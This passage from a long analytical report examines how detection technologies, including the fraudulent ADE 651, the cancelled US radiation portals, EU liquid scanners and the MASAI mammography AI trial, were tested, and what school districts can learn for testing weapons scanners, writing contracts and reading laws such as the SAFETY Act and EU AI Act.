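| ADE 651 | Points to explosives from a distance | Searches of vehicles | Outside tests, then a British criminal trial | Seller jailed in 2013, device still in use weeks later |
| Advanced Spectroscopic Portal | Tells dangerous radiation from harmless | A second scan and an officer with a handheld detector | US government tests from 2005 to 2010 | Cancelled in 2011 |
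| New European cabin-bag scanners | Check large bottles inside the bag | The 100 ml limit and the unpacking of liquids | Official approval, then a technical review | Limit restored in 2024, one model approved again in 2025 |
| AI in the MASAI trial | Picks out the mammograms that need two readers | The second radiologist | Randomised trial by medical researchers | 44 percent less reading, no evidence of more missed cancers |

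### A bomb detector that worked no better than chance

The ADE 651 was a pistol-sized plastic device with a metal antenna. James McCormick, the British businessman who sold it, said it could detect plastic explosive from 600 yards away and that users could program it to find ivory or hundred-dollar bills instead, according to VICE's *'Magic Wand' Bomb Detector Creator Found Guilty of Fraud* (2013). RFE/RL's *Iraq* (2013) reports further claims that it worked under water and from the air. Murphy (2013) writes in *Iraqi government still using bomb detectors it knows are faulty* that the device began appearing at Iraqi checkpoints around 2008, where people who knew about explosives laughed at it.

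The sentencing judge in *R -v- James McCormick*, Hone (2013), said McCormick sold more than 7,000 of the devices for $2,500 to $30,000 each, and that each cost him less than $50. Hone described the device as crude plastic parts with a disconnected antenna and said it detected explosives "no better than random chance".

A detector that works at chance has a hit rate equal to its false alarm rate. If it flagged one car in ten, guards who searched those cars would find, on average, at most a tenth of the bombs, the same as if they had picked cars at random. Its positive predictive value would equal the base rate, so a flagged car would be no more likely than any other to contain a bomb. Guards would still find something occasionally, and those who did would have a memorable reason to believe the device worked.

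The other nine cars posed the greater danger. Guards stopped vehicles and passed the device over them, according to Harris Online, the website of a radio host who had covered the fraud. If they trusted it, they had no reason to open the boot of a car that produced no signal. It is uncertain how many searches the device replaced. Hone accepted that Iraqi checkpoints also used other detection equipment, and that nobody could prove the device had caused a particular death. But he concluded that it had created a false sense of security and had probably contributed to deaths and injuries.

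StrategyPage (2013) reports that repeated tests exposed the bomb detector as a fake and that British authorities told the Iraqi government it did not work. Machine Design's *“Inventor” of Fake Bomb Detector Headed to Jail, Finally* reports that scientists at several universities and at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, also questioned the claims made for it.

A buyer could have run a convincing test in an afternoon. A tester would hide explosives in one of ten closed boxes, chosen at random, and repeat this ten times. Someone guessing would be right about once, and would have only about one chance in 600 of being right five times or more. Nobody in the room should know which box holds the explosives. McCormick told Iraqi officials that the detector worked on the same principles as dowsing, and a loose antenna can follow tiny hand movements, so an operator who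 knows the answer may make it point there without meaning to.

The evidence against the device took a long time to have any effect. British police arrested McCormick in January 2010, a jury convicted him of fraud in April 2013, and Hone gave him the maximum sentence of ten years. Iraqi police were still using the device months after the British warning, and Murphy found it still in use weeks after the sentence. Some officials may have had their own reasons not to want a test. StrategyPage reports that an Iraqi general was in jail, charged with taking millions of dollars in bribes to buy $85 million worth of the devices.

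Evolv's scanner caught more than half of the large knives even in the 2021 stadium test, so it is not a fraud of this kind. But the Iraqi case shows that even after a detector is proven to fail, searches don't resume until someone with authority over the checkpoint orders them.

### Cargo monitors that contractors adjusted to the test

Trucks and containers entering the United States pass between radiation monitors, which detect radiation but can't identify its source. Granite, ceramic tiles and cat litter set off alarms. After an alarm, customs officers run the cargo through another monitor and use a handheld detector to identify the source. This secondary screening typically takes about 15 minutes.

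In 2005, the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, part of the Department of Homeland Security, began developing the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, a monitor that could both detect radiation and identify its source. If it worked, officers would need to stop fewer trucks full of tiles. The office's director told Congress that this was the monitor's main benefit. Each new monitor cost about $377,000, compared with $55,000 for an existing one.

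The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a long series of reports on the project titled *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*. The 2006 report, the first to examine the case for buying the new monitors, found that the detection office's cost-benefit analysis assumed a hit rate the office had never measured. The analysis assumed the monitors would correctly identify highly enriched uranium, a material for nuclear weapons, 95 percent of the time. In the office's own tests the year before, prototypes from the three winning companies identified it 70 to 88 percent of the time in the simplest case and much less often in harder ones. Officials said the monitors would improve, but did not say how or when they would reach 95 percent.

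The analysis counted the time that fewer false alarms would save but left out the harm from missing a real threat, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored best. The office also had not fully estimated the current cost of secondary screening, so nobody could calculate the saving.

Customs officials told GAO that secondary screening used staff who could do other work, which was the problem the monitors were meant to solve. But they also said that the existing system gave the best coverage available and had no significant impact on commerce.

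Congress would not release money for full production until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified a "significant increase in operational effectiveness", so the detection office ran new tests in Nevada in early 2007. Aloise and Rhodes (2007), in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, testified for GAO that the contractors had rehearsed with almost all of the materials in the formal tests, collecting data on those materials and adjusting their software to recognise them.

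GAO called this method biased. Similarly, a weapons detector that its maker has tuned to a district's ten test items may do well on those items but badly on others that students bring.

Aloise and Rhodes also found that the detection office had compared the new machine with a weakened version of the human check. When a handheld detector gives an unclear result, customs officers must send the reading to the agency's scientists, but the office left this step out. It had also turned down a suggestion from national laboratory experts to use harder test materials, because it could not get them before the June 2007 certification deadline.

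An independent review team disagreed with GAO about whether the tests were biased. Its chair, Thompson (2008), in *Nuclear Smuggling Detection*, told Congress that the test procedures were "not ideal" but that the team had found no evidence that they had biased the results or that anyone had manipulated them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because GAO objected to a procedure that made good results likely, while the team looked for signs that the results were wrong. Neither thought the tests justified buying the monitors. The team said the tests' limitations made it "almost impossible" to evaluate the monitors' performance, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Says Independent Report on DNDO Confirms Earlier Findings*.

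Thompson also gave the best argument for the new machine. Results from the handheld detectors varied widely with the officer's judgment, where the officer held the device, and whether the officer was tired or inattentive. A fixed monitor that worked as intended would remove much of that variation. Anyone deciding whether to replace a human check needs to test that check as well as the machine, but school districts seldom know how many weapons their own searchers would find.

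### Small samples and misleading averages

Some of the test results were also too imprecise to use. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *GAO*, GAO found that the detection office might report that a monitor identified a source about half the time when the true figure could be anywhere from 15 to 85 percent. Four successes in eight runs give a standard 95 percent confidence interval about that wide. A school that carries a test knife through its scanner eight times will learn equally little about how often the scanner detects it.

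Testing improved in 2008, when testers measured how performance changed as the task got harder. But an expert committee objected in the National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011) that the detection office then averaged all the runs for each source into one number. Such an average depends on how often the testers repeated each case.

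The same thing could easily happen with weapons. Suppose a scanner detects every handgun in a test and half of the knives. Its overall hit rate is 75 percent if the test includes 10 runs of each, but the same scanner scores 88 percent with 30 handgun runs and 10 knife runs. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate hit rate, with its margin of error, for each kind of item.

The committee also thought the detection office had overlooked a cheaper option. Government scientists had analysed readings from officers' existing handheld detectors with better software, which the department already owned. The results were much better than before. In some cases they were also better than the new monitors' results, though most of those differences were within the margin of error, and in other cases they were worse.

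A handheld detector cost about $27,000 over its lifetime, and a new monitor about $1.2 million. The committee acknowledged that the software still needed work before officers could use it on the spot, and that officers could not easily reach every part of a container. It concluded only that the option should be included in the comparison. Few school districts seem to make a similar comparison between a better detector and better-trained searchers with more time.

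### What the field tests found

In July 2008, the department set criteria for the new monitors. Among trucks whose only radiation came from harmless natural materials, they had to send at least 80 percent fewer to secondary screening than the old monitors did. The requirements for finding weapons material were less ambitious. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, another report in the series, noted in June 2009 that the criteria required only a marginal improvement in detecting certain nuclear materials, even though the detection office considered this a key weakness of the existing monitors.

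Customs then tried the monitors at working ports and border crossings. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) describes three attempts. In the first, in early 2009, the new monitors sent more trucks to secondary screening than the old ones. Engineers raised the alarm threshold, and in the second attempt that summer, the monitors sent about 70 percent fewer trucks.

That was close to the target, but most of the remaining alarms falsely indicated material for a nuclear weapon, and officers had to inspect those trucks thoroughly. Suppose the old monitors would have stopped 100 harmless trucks for 15 minutes each, or 25 hours in all. If the new ones stopped 30 trucks and each thorough inspection took 50 minutes, the total would still be 25 hours, and customs would save no time. GAO also warned that repeated false alarms of this kind could make officers sceptical of later ones.

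During the same trial, one of the new monitors shut down without signaling that it had stopped screening. An officer relying on it would have let unscreened cargo into the country. Customs avoided this only because it was running the old monitors alongside the new ones. A school that stops searching bags the day a scanner arrives has no such backup in the first months, when it knows least about the machine.

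The department dropped its plan to use the new monitors for primary screening and tried them for secondary screening alone. Deploying them only there would have cost about $350 million instead of $2 billion to $3 billion. In the last field test, in autumn 2010, the monitors failed six of the ten criteria. They sometimes would not start in the morning or run for a full day, and they raised so many alarms that customs had to suspend testing at times to clear the traffic.

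The secretary told Congress in October 2011 that she was cancelling the programme. Officials said the monitors were unsuitable partly because trucks could not keep to the low speed the monitors required, but the officials could not give GAO any data to support this.

The testing was slow and often poor, but it achieved its main purpose. Customs officers kept their old monitors and handheld detectors throughout, so the country never depended on the detection office's assumed figure of 95 percent. In a review of the project's mistakes, the department warned managers not to believe in a programme so strongly that they ignore early signs of trouble.

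### Europe's limit on liquids

The 100 ml limit on liquid containers in cabin baggage works as a check that doesn't depend on a detector, though it isn't a search. A screener can see that a bottle is too big without knowing what is in it. Without the limit, the scanner and its operator have to check the contents of large bottles.

Newer scanners that produce three-dimensional images seemed good enough to justify relaxing the limits on liquids in cabin bags. The European Union approved them, and some airports that installed them let passengers carry larger bottles and leave both the bottles and their laptops in the bag. The airports' trade association, ACI EUROPE, said in *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* (2024) that the machines met "best in class detection standards".

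Then a technical report found that the scanners' software could not guarantee reliable results for larger containers. Gulf Today's *European airports reimpose 100ml limit on liquid items in hand baggage* (2024) attributes the report to the European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental body. Britain restored the 100ml limit in June 2024 at the six airports that had the scanners, according to Voyages d'Affaires' *The European Union again limits the use of liquid containers at airports*. On 29 July, the European Commission adopted a regulation restoring the limit from 1 September across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

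LBC's *European airports reintroduce 100ml limit on liquids following issues with new scanners* (2024) reports that the Commission said it was responding to a temporary technical issue, not "any new threat". The Commission withdrew only the permission that the evidence no longer supported. Airports could keep using the scanners, and Eindhoven Airport (2024) told passengers that the other rules had not changed.

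Airports had spent heavily on officially approved scanners, and ACI EUROPE complained that the Commission had set no timetable for lifting the restriction. It called for steps to restore trust in the EU's certification system, according to International Airport Review's *EU regulations change to restrict use of C3 scanners*. The complaint is fair as a criticism of the original approval, but it is a weak argument for leaving the higher limit in place, because what an airport spent on a scanner does not affect what the scanner can detect.

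In 2025, one scanner, the Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX from Smiths Detection, regained its approval for liquids. Airport Industry-News' *EU lifts 100ml restriction on carriage of liquids* explains that passengers may carry containers of up to two litres at airports equipped with this scanner. The 100 ml limit still applies where no approved machine is in use, so the article's opening line overstates the change when it says that the EU has eliminated the limit.

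The old precaution returned at European airports about five weeks after the regulation. The FTC's order against Evolv didn't require schools to bring back any of their old precautions.

### Swedish mammograms with one reader instead of two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that needed two radiologists. The software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious findings for them, as Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* explains.

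Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). They left 19 women out of the analysis. Most of the funding came from cancer charities and public bodies, which makes the result more credible than a test by the software's seller.

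A low score reduced the number of human readers from two to one, whereas an alarm-only protocol has no human check unless the alarm goes off. A school that copied the reader design would search every student briefly and search those who set off an alarm more thoroughly.

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent in results published in 2023, and the AI group later showed a 29 percent increase in cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If standard practice means 200 readings for every 100 women, a 44 percent cut leaves 112. Roughly 12 women in 100 would therefore have had a second reader. (This ignores the meetings at which radiologists discuss doubtful cases.)

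The extra detections did not come with many more false alarms. Epocrates reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. About 15 in every 1,000 healthy women received a false alarm with either method.

The main results, published in January 2026, concerned *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other.

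With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates work out to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from these counts puts the true rate with AI anywhere from a third lower to nearly a fifth higher than with double reading. The researchers concluded that the AI method was *non-inferior*, meaning they could rule out its being worse by more than a margin chosen in advance.

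ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* went further, saying that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12 percent. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, also promoted the 12 percent reduction, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial*. The figure is correct for the women in the trial, but a hospital shouldn't treat a vendor's claim as an expected benefit. The trial supports the narrower claim that a programme can drop most second readings without missing many more cancers.

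The evidence that AI raised the hit rate is stronger. Standard double reading found 73.8 percent of the cancers detected at screening or in the interval after it. If the 93 interval cancers were the other 26.2 percent, radiologists found about 262 at screening. A 29 percent increase would bring that to about 338 in the AI group, which had 82 interval cancers, for a hit rate of about 80 percent. The difference in hit rate was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

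The increase in cancers found at screening may still exaggerate the benefit. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have made the woman ill. But ScreenPoint reports 27 percent fewer interval cancers of more aggressive types, which suggests that some of the extra detections mattered.

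Every radiologist in the AI group had both the risk scores and the marks on the images, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also didn't test what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans. Earlier experiments found that radiologists sometimes follow wrong suggestions from AI, but over the whole trial the help evidently outweighed any such harm. In a news release quoted by AJMC, Gommers says the results "potentially justify" using AI to relieve radiologists, which is a cautious claim that fits the evidence.

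### Why follow-up finds missed cancers but not missed weapons

The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers without re-examining the women who had been cleared, because a tumour that radiologists overlook usually keeps growing. The woman notices a lump, a doctor diagnoses the cancer, and the health service records it. Researchers can then look up which method the radiologists used to read her last mammogram.

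Not every interval cancer is a miss, since some tumours start or become visible only after the scan. Random assignment should make these tumours about equally common in both groups, so if one group has many more interval cancers, the likely reason is the way radiologists read the scans.

A student who gets a weapon past a school's detector usually takes it home that afternoon. The weapon causes no symptoms, and no register records it. Staff may still hear about some missed weapons, but they don't know what share.

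Without knowing what share of misses come to light, we can't estimate the hit rate well from a count of known misses. Suppose one student in 5,000 is armed on a given day, which means students bring weapons to Baltimore's 27 high schools about 500 times a year. Suppose also that the schools learn of five missed weapons in a year. If one miss in ten comes to light, there were 50 misses and the scanners caught 90 percent of the weapons. If one in 50 comes to light, there were 250 misses and the scanners caught half.

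A randomised trial of schools would not solve this. A district could put scanners in half of its schools and count the weapons that staff later found in all of them. But scanners can lead students to leave weapons at home and staff to stop looking for them, and either effect would reduce the number found. By contrast, a mammogram doesn't affect whether a woman already has a tumour, and a doctor who examines a lump doesn't ignore it because the patient's last scan was clear.

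A school's closest substitute for follow-up is a covert test, which lets it count the misses directly, as US officials did with nuclear material in Nevada. The result applies only to the items tested, and it is unreliable even for those if the manufacturer has had a chance to practise on them.

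## Site tests, contracts and laws that tie searches to proven performance

A district can test its own scanner and base its search rules on the results. The district needs to know what share of test items the scanner misses and what share of ordinary students set it off, both at the sensitivity setting it will use every day.

Coweta County, Georgia, planned to test a new weapons detector at a high school football game in November 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Why fans will see weapons detectors at Friday's Coweta football game*). A game gives staff useful practice, but it is a poor guide to how often the detector will raise false alarms on a school morning, because football fans don't bring laptops and binders and the county was enforcing a clear-bag policy there.

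### Testing the detector

The district should first list the weapons it most wants to keep out, such as handguns and large knives, and test each kind separately. It should choose the test items itself and not show them to the seller beforehand, so that nobody can tune the software to them. Testers should work when no students are in the building, use inert items and tell the police. Several people should take turns in every lane, carrying ordinary school bags. If one person carries one knife through one lane 60 times, the result is weak evidence about other knives, and the passes may not count as the 60 separate trials that the formula below requires.

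Suppose the scanner misses a share m of one kind of item. The chance that it detects all of n test items is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect run:

upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes | Misses | Miss rates that fit the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Up to 14% |
| 60 | 0 | Up to 5% |
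| 299 | 0 | Up to 1% |
| 24 | 10 | 22% to 63% |

The last row is the 2021 stadium test of Evolv's scanner, which missed large knives in ten of 24 passes. If the true miss rate were 22 percent, ten or more misses would happen only about one time in 40, and ten or fewer would be just as unlikely if it were 63 percent. The scanner's hit rate for those knives was therefore probably between 37 and 78 percent. A school worried about knives could still have used this wide range, because even at a hit rate of 78 percent, a protocol of searching people only when the scanner alarms would let through more than one knife in five.

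Sixty passes with each of four kinds of weapon, or 240 in total, take two hours in one lane at two passes a minute. That is a small effort compared with a contract that lasts several years.

False alarms are much easier to measure because they are common. If 10 percent of the 519 students entering an average Baltimore high school set off an alarm, one morning's count has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. But the alarm rate varies from day to day, and the observers in New York saw far more alarms on rainy days. A school should count alarms for at least a week, preferably one with some rain, and time the searches. It can use both measurements to work out how many searchers it needs.

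The district can repeat this at several settings and choose the lowest sensitivity at which the upper bound on missed guns is acceptable. If it can't staff the searches at that setting, it needs more searchers, fewer entrances or a different detector. If it lowers the sensitivity further to shorten the queue, it may miss more guns than it considers acceptable.

Camera systems also need a coverage test. Omnilert told Undark (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*) that the Antioch shooter had not brandished his gun in view of "cameras running visual gun detection". The company has since recommended that schools run the software on every eligible camera where feasible. Some cameras in a building may therefore only record, so a school should find out which ones run the software. It should then tell the police and the monitoring centre about the test and have a tester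 walk through the empty building with an inert replica. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

### Scoring the detector and the search separately

In April 2024, a student walked through metal detectors at a Dallas school and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed "human error", Blad reports. If they were right, a better detector might have made no difference. The following year, a student got a gun into the same school through a locked side door that a classmate opened for him, and he wounded four people. Testing the main entrance would not have revealed that weakness.

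A covert test should record whether the detector raised an alarm, whether staff stopped the tester, and whether they found the item. Suppose a school runs 20 tests. The scanner raises an alarm in 14, and staff find the item in 12 of those. The checkpoint has stopped 60 percent of the items, and the scanner missed six of the eight that got through. A second school could get the same 60 percent with a scanner that raised an alarm every time and searchers who overlooked eight items. Raising the scanner's sensitivity might help the first school, but it would probably worsen the second school's results by giving its searchers more people to check.

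Twenty covert tests are too few to judge the search precisely. Finding 12 items after 14 alarms is consistent with a search success rate anywhere from about 57 to 98 percent. It would be cheaper to test the detector openly, outside school hours, and use covert tests mainly to measure the search, with an item that reliably sets off the scanner. One such covert test a month in each of Baltimore's 27 high schools would give 243 tests in a nine-month school year. If staff found 90 percent of the items, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

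The police dispatcher and the school's own officer must know about every covert test. At Kenwood, officers drew guns on a student who was holding a bag of chips, so nobody should carry a realistic replica into an occupied school. Testers can check just as well whether staff search properly by using a harmless object that sets off the scanner and is labeled "test item."

### Testing again after a change

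A test result applies only to the setting and software that the district tested. Evolv announced version 6.0 of Express as an upgrade with "enhanced threat detection" and offered it to all of the more than 2,000 systems then in use. An update that improves detection of most weapons can still make the scanner worse at detecting another type, or raise more false alarms over a particular school's laptops.

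A full retest after each update may be too much work, but a short one can catch a large change. Suppose a scanner normally misses 5 percent of handguns. After an update, the school makes 20 passes with a handgun and repeats the full test if the scanner misses more than two. The short test would catch a rise in the miss rate to 30 percent about 96 times in 100, but a rise to 15 percent only about 60 times in 100. It would also cause an unnecessary full test about 8 times in 100.

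Passing a test item through the scanner once each morning is also worthwhile. This can't measure a hit rate, but it would reveal a scanner that had stopped working without warning, like the radiation monitor that shut down during the US customs trial.

### Turning a claim into a contract term

A buyer who wants to hold a seller to its claims needs at least four terms in the contract:

- a hit rate for each kind of weapon and a false alarm rate, both at a named setting
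- the right to test the detector and publish the results
- notice before any software change that affects detection
- the right to leave without a penalty if the detector fails the test

The contract must also define failure. Suppose the seller promises that the scanner will detect 90 percent of handguns, and the district tests it by carrying a handgun through it 60 times. A scanner that detects exactly 90 percent will miss six on average. If the contract counts seven misses as a failure, that scanner will fail about 39 percent of the time by chance. If the contract counts 11 misses as a failure, the scanner will fail only about 3 percent of the time, but one that detects just 75 percent of handguns will still pass about 9 percent of the time. Running more trials reduces both risks.

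In an undated contract for customers who lease its Express scanner through Johnson Controls, a building-technology company, Evolv promises that the scanner will perform as its documentation specifies for at least one year after deployment. Customers can enforce a hit rate during that period only if the documentation gives one. Under the contract, nothing Evolv's employees say counts as a warranty unless it appears in the agreement, so a salesperson's promise about knives would not count on its own. The contract appears on a website that collects product manuals.

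Johnson Controls disclaims all warranties of its own. If a court finds it liable anyway, the contract limits damages to what the customer paid for installation.

The initial term is 60 months, four years longer than the minimum performance warranty. A customer who leaves early owes 90 percent of the remaining fees. If the district left after one year because it no longer trusted the scanner, it would still pay about 55 of the 60 months' fees, saving only 8 percent.

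The same contract allows remote software updates, but its maintenance clause doesn't require Johnson Controls to tell the customer what has changed. The documentation is confidential. A district can probably still publish its own test results, because the contract exempts information that a customer develops independently. But the exemption covers only work done without Evolv's confidential information, and a tester who follows the manual has arguably used some. An explicit right to publish would remove that doubt.

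Publishing every result could help someone choose a weapon that the scanner often misses. A district could instead publish its false alarm rate and the number of tests it ran, and share the hit rate for each item privately with its board and with other districts considering the same scanner.

These terms may be open to negotiation. Evolv's performance promise applies "unless otherwise specified" in the order documents, so a district could ask to have its performance numbers written into them. Small districts have less bargaining power than large ones, but they could buy together.

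According to Blad, Evolv later reported that five of the 65 districts that could cancel under the FTC settlement asked to do so. Many of the others may have been satisfied, but the right to cancel would have been of limited use to a district that had never tested its scanner, because it would have had little evidence on which to decide.

### Unsupported claims and the SAFETY Act

US law doesn't require a company to prove a scanner's hit rate before selling the scanner to a school. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive advertising, and under the FTC's long-standing policy, every seller of detectors, not only Evolv, needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Undark reports that Samuel Levine, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said claims about technology, including AI, "need to be backed up".

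However, the seller doesn't have to publish its evidence, and only the government can sue under the Act. A school that bought a scanner because of a false claim has to rely on its contract or state law.

Sellers also advertise a federal designation that a buyer could easily mistake for proof of performance. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 so that the fear of lawsuits after a terrorist attack would not keep companies from selling anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the scheme, and DHS's *FAQs* describe two levels of protection:

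| | Designation | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller must show | Effectiveness in operational tests or earlier use | Also that the product will perform as intended, meets the seller's own specifications and is safe to use |
| What the seller gets | A cap on liability and no punitive damages | Also a presumption that a defence available to government contractors applies |

DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists Evolv Express as approved on 29 March 2022, with expiry on 31 March 2027. Evolv describes the award as a Designation, the lower level. The DHS entry gives no hit rate, false alarm rate or sensitivity setting. It lists Express as a "non-conventional Walk-Through Metal Detector", which is close to the FTC's view that Evolv's contrast with metal detectors was mostly marketing. On the same list, four conventional walk-through models from Garrett have a Designation, and one also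 has a Certification.

Even a Certification would not show a school how well a product detects weapons, because a product can meet its seller's specifications and still miss many knives if the specifications allow it. The Designation is some evidence in Evolv's favour, because DHS requires proof of effectiveness, but the public entry doesn't show what that proof was.

The SAFETY Act's legal protection would rarely matter in a school either. According to DHS's *Benefits To Your Company*, the protection covers only claims from an event that the Secretary of Homeland Security has designated an act of terrorism. Without that designation, a student injured with a knife that the detector missed can sue as if the Act did not exist.

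Evolv's descriptions of the award have become more careful and less likely to mislead a school. When Express received it, Evolv said designated technologies had "undergone rigorous use and review". When it later announced the award for the eXpedite bag scanner, Evolv said the Act "may provide certain liability protections", subject to the designation's scope and conditions.

Sellers must notify DHS of significant changes to a designated product, but not of routine ones. A school therefore can't assume that DHS has reviewed the software version it now uses.

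### State bills that require detectors but not tests

In 2026, Georgia nearly required weapons detection in every public school. The bill had passed the House by late February, and on 31 March the Los Angeles Times, in *Georgia could become the first state to require weapon detection* (2026), reported that it was close to passing. The Senate set it aside the same day, and it died on 2 April, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1023* (2026). Supporters would have to introduce a new bill in the next legislature.

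One committee version of the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1023* (2026) required systems "capable of detecting the presence of weapons" at all main entrances. It set no minimum hit rate, required no testing and did not mention a search after an alarm. A school could arguably have complied with a detector that found only one gun in ten, and with no staff to search bags. That version would have taken effect in July 2027, and the last version in January 2028.

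The sponsor, Chuck Efstration, compared the requirement with security at Georgia's courthouses. State Representative David Wilkerson pointed out a weakness in such comparisons, which is that the state's grants would pay only for hardware and not for "what it takes to actually find out what happens when it goes off", according to WSB-TV's *Weapon detection systems would be required in all Georgia schools* (2026). At an athletic event, he said, several people stand by to check bags. Cobb County has 109 schools, so it would need 109 people every morning to put one searcher at one entrance in each. An official there told lawmakers that many districts had already committed their safety grants to school police.

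The bill's supporters could cite Atlanta, where 32 guns were found in the city's schools in the year before new scanners arrived and four have been found so far in the 2025–26 school year. The school district's police chief, Ronald Applin, gave those figures to the Los Angeles Times. As in Prince William County and Alexandria, the fall could reflect deterrence or missed guns, and the second figure covers only part of a year. A state could get better evidence by requiring covert tests as a condition of its grants.

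Blad reports that similar bills in South Carolina and Rhode Island had not reached a full vote in either chamber by late March 2026. In 2025, a Tennessee legislator instead proposed grants for districts to pilot detectors. Districts can measure the hit rate in a pilot only if someone carries test items through the detectors.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers weapons scanners

The European Union's AI Act has much more detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Most weapons scanners probably fall outside that class.

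*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an independent assessment under certain EU product laws. Or its intended use can appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The full draft describes that list as exhaustive, so a use doesn't become high-risk merely because it seems dangerous.

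The law-enforcement part of Annex III covers polygraphs, profiling, tools that evaluate evidence, and tools that assess whether someone may become a victim or an offender. It does not cover tools that look for a knife in a bag. The education part covers detecting prohibited behaviour by students, but the Act limits this to behaviour during tests, so it applies to cheating and not to weapons screening.

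Camera systems are harder to classify because Annex III also includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. Software that sends gun alarms straight to the police could be said to do this. One could also argue that it only reports a possible gun, and a dispatcher decides whether to send officers. Adding a human reviewer would not settle this, since under the Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose. Software that also recognised faces would raise separate questions under the Act's rules on biometrics.

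*AI-supported visual weapon detection in Europe* (2026), a trade article from Euro Security, concludes that systems for detecting dangerous objects would "probably" be high-risk, but it doesn't cite the provision that would make them so. The Commission's draft guidelines are better evidence, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out.

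The product laws don't clearly make walk-through scanners high-risk either. Airport scanners come under aviation security law, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. However, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI in airport security equipment.

The high-risk duties are not in force yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems, including those for law enforcement and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate rule that gives older systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

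### What the Act would require

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to give its customers usable instructions. These must include the system's tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce it, planned changes to the system, and the measures for human oversight. A US district could copy much of this list into its contract, but it would still need to add a hit rate for each weapon and setting.

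Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely, or rely too much, on a system's output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk.

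For a school, the word "authority" would matter as much as "training". A searcher who knows that the scanner misses knives can do little about it if the rules forbid searching anyone who hasn't set off an alarm.

Article 14 also has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where applying it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't apply to gun detection, but separate checks could reduce social loafing there too, because two reviewers who each record a decision before seeing the other's have less opportunity to leave the work to each other.

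### The dispute over human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. People often can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and fail to notice a system's mistakes. Yet the promise that a person will check every decision makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool, and lets the government's leaders and the tool's seller blame that person when something goes wrong.

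A school district can describe its weapons scanner as one tool among several and say that trained staff make the final decision, even if those staff never see anyone the scanner has cleared. If a weapon then gets in, the district may blame a searcher who had no reason to stop the student carrying it.

The argument against human oversight is weaker for searches after an alarm. Much of the evidence for it comes from people who judge predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and can't check the answer when they decide. A searcher can open the bag and get information that the scanner lacks, though she may still search badly.

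In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price also criticise laws that simply add a person to an automated system, but they focus more on how to make the combination work. They argue that lawmakers should decide what the person is there to do, because correcting errors, explaining a decision and treating someone with dignity require different skills and conditions. A school might want a searcher to do all three. She can explain an alarm and treat a student kindly in a few seconds, but finding a well-wrapped knife takes longer.

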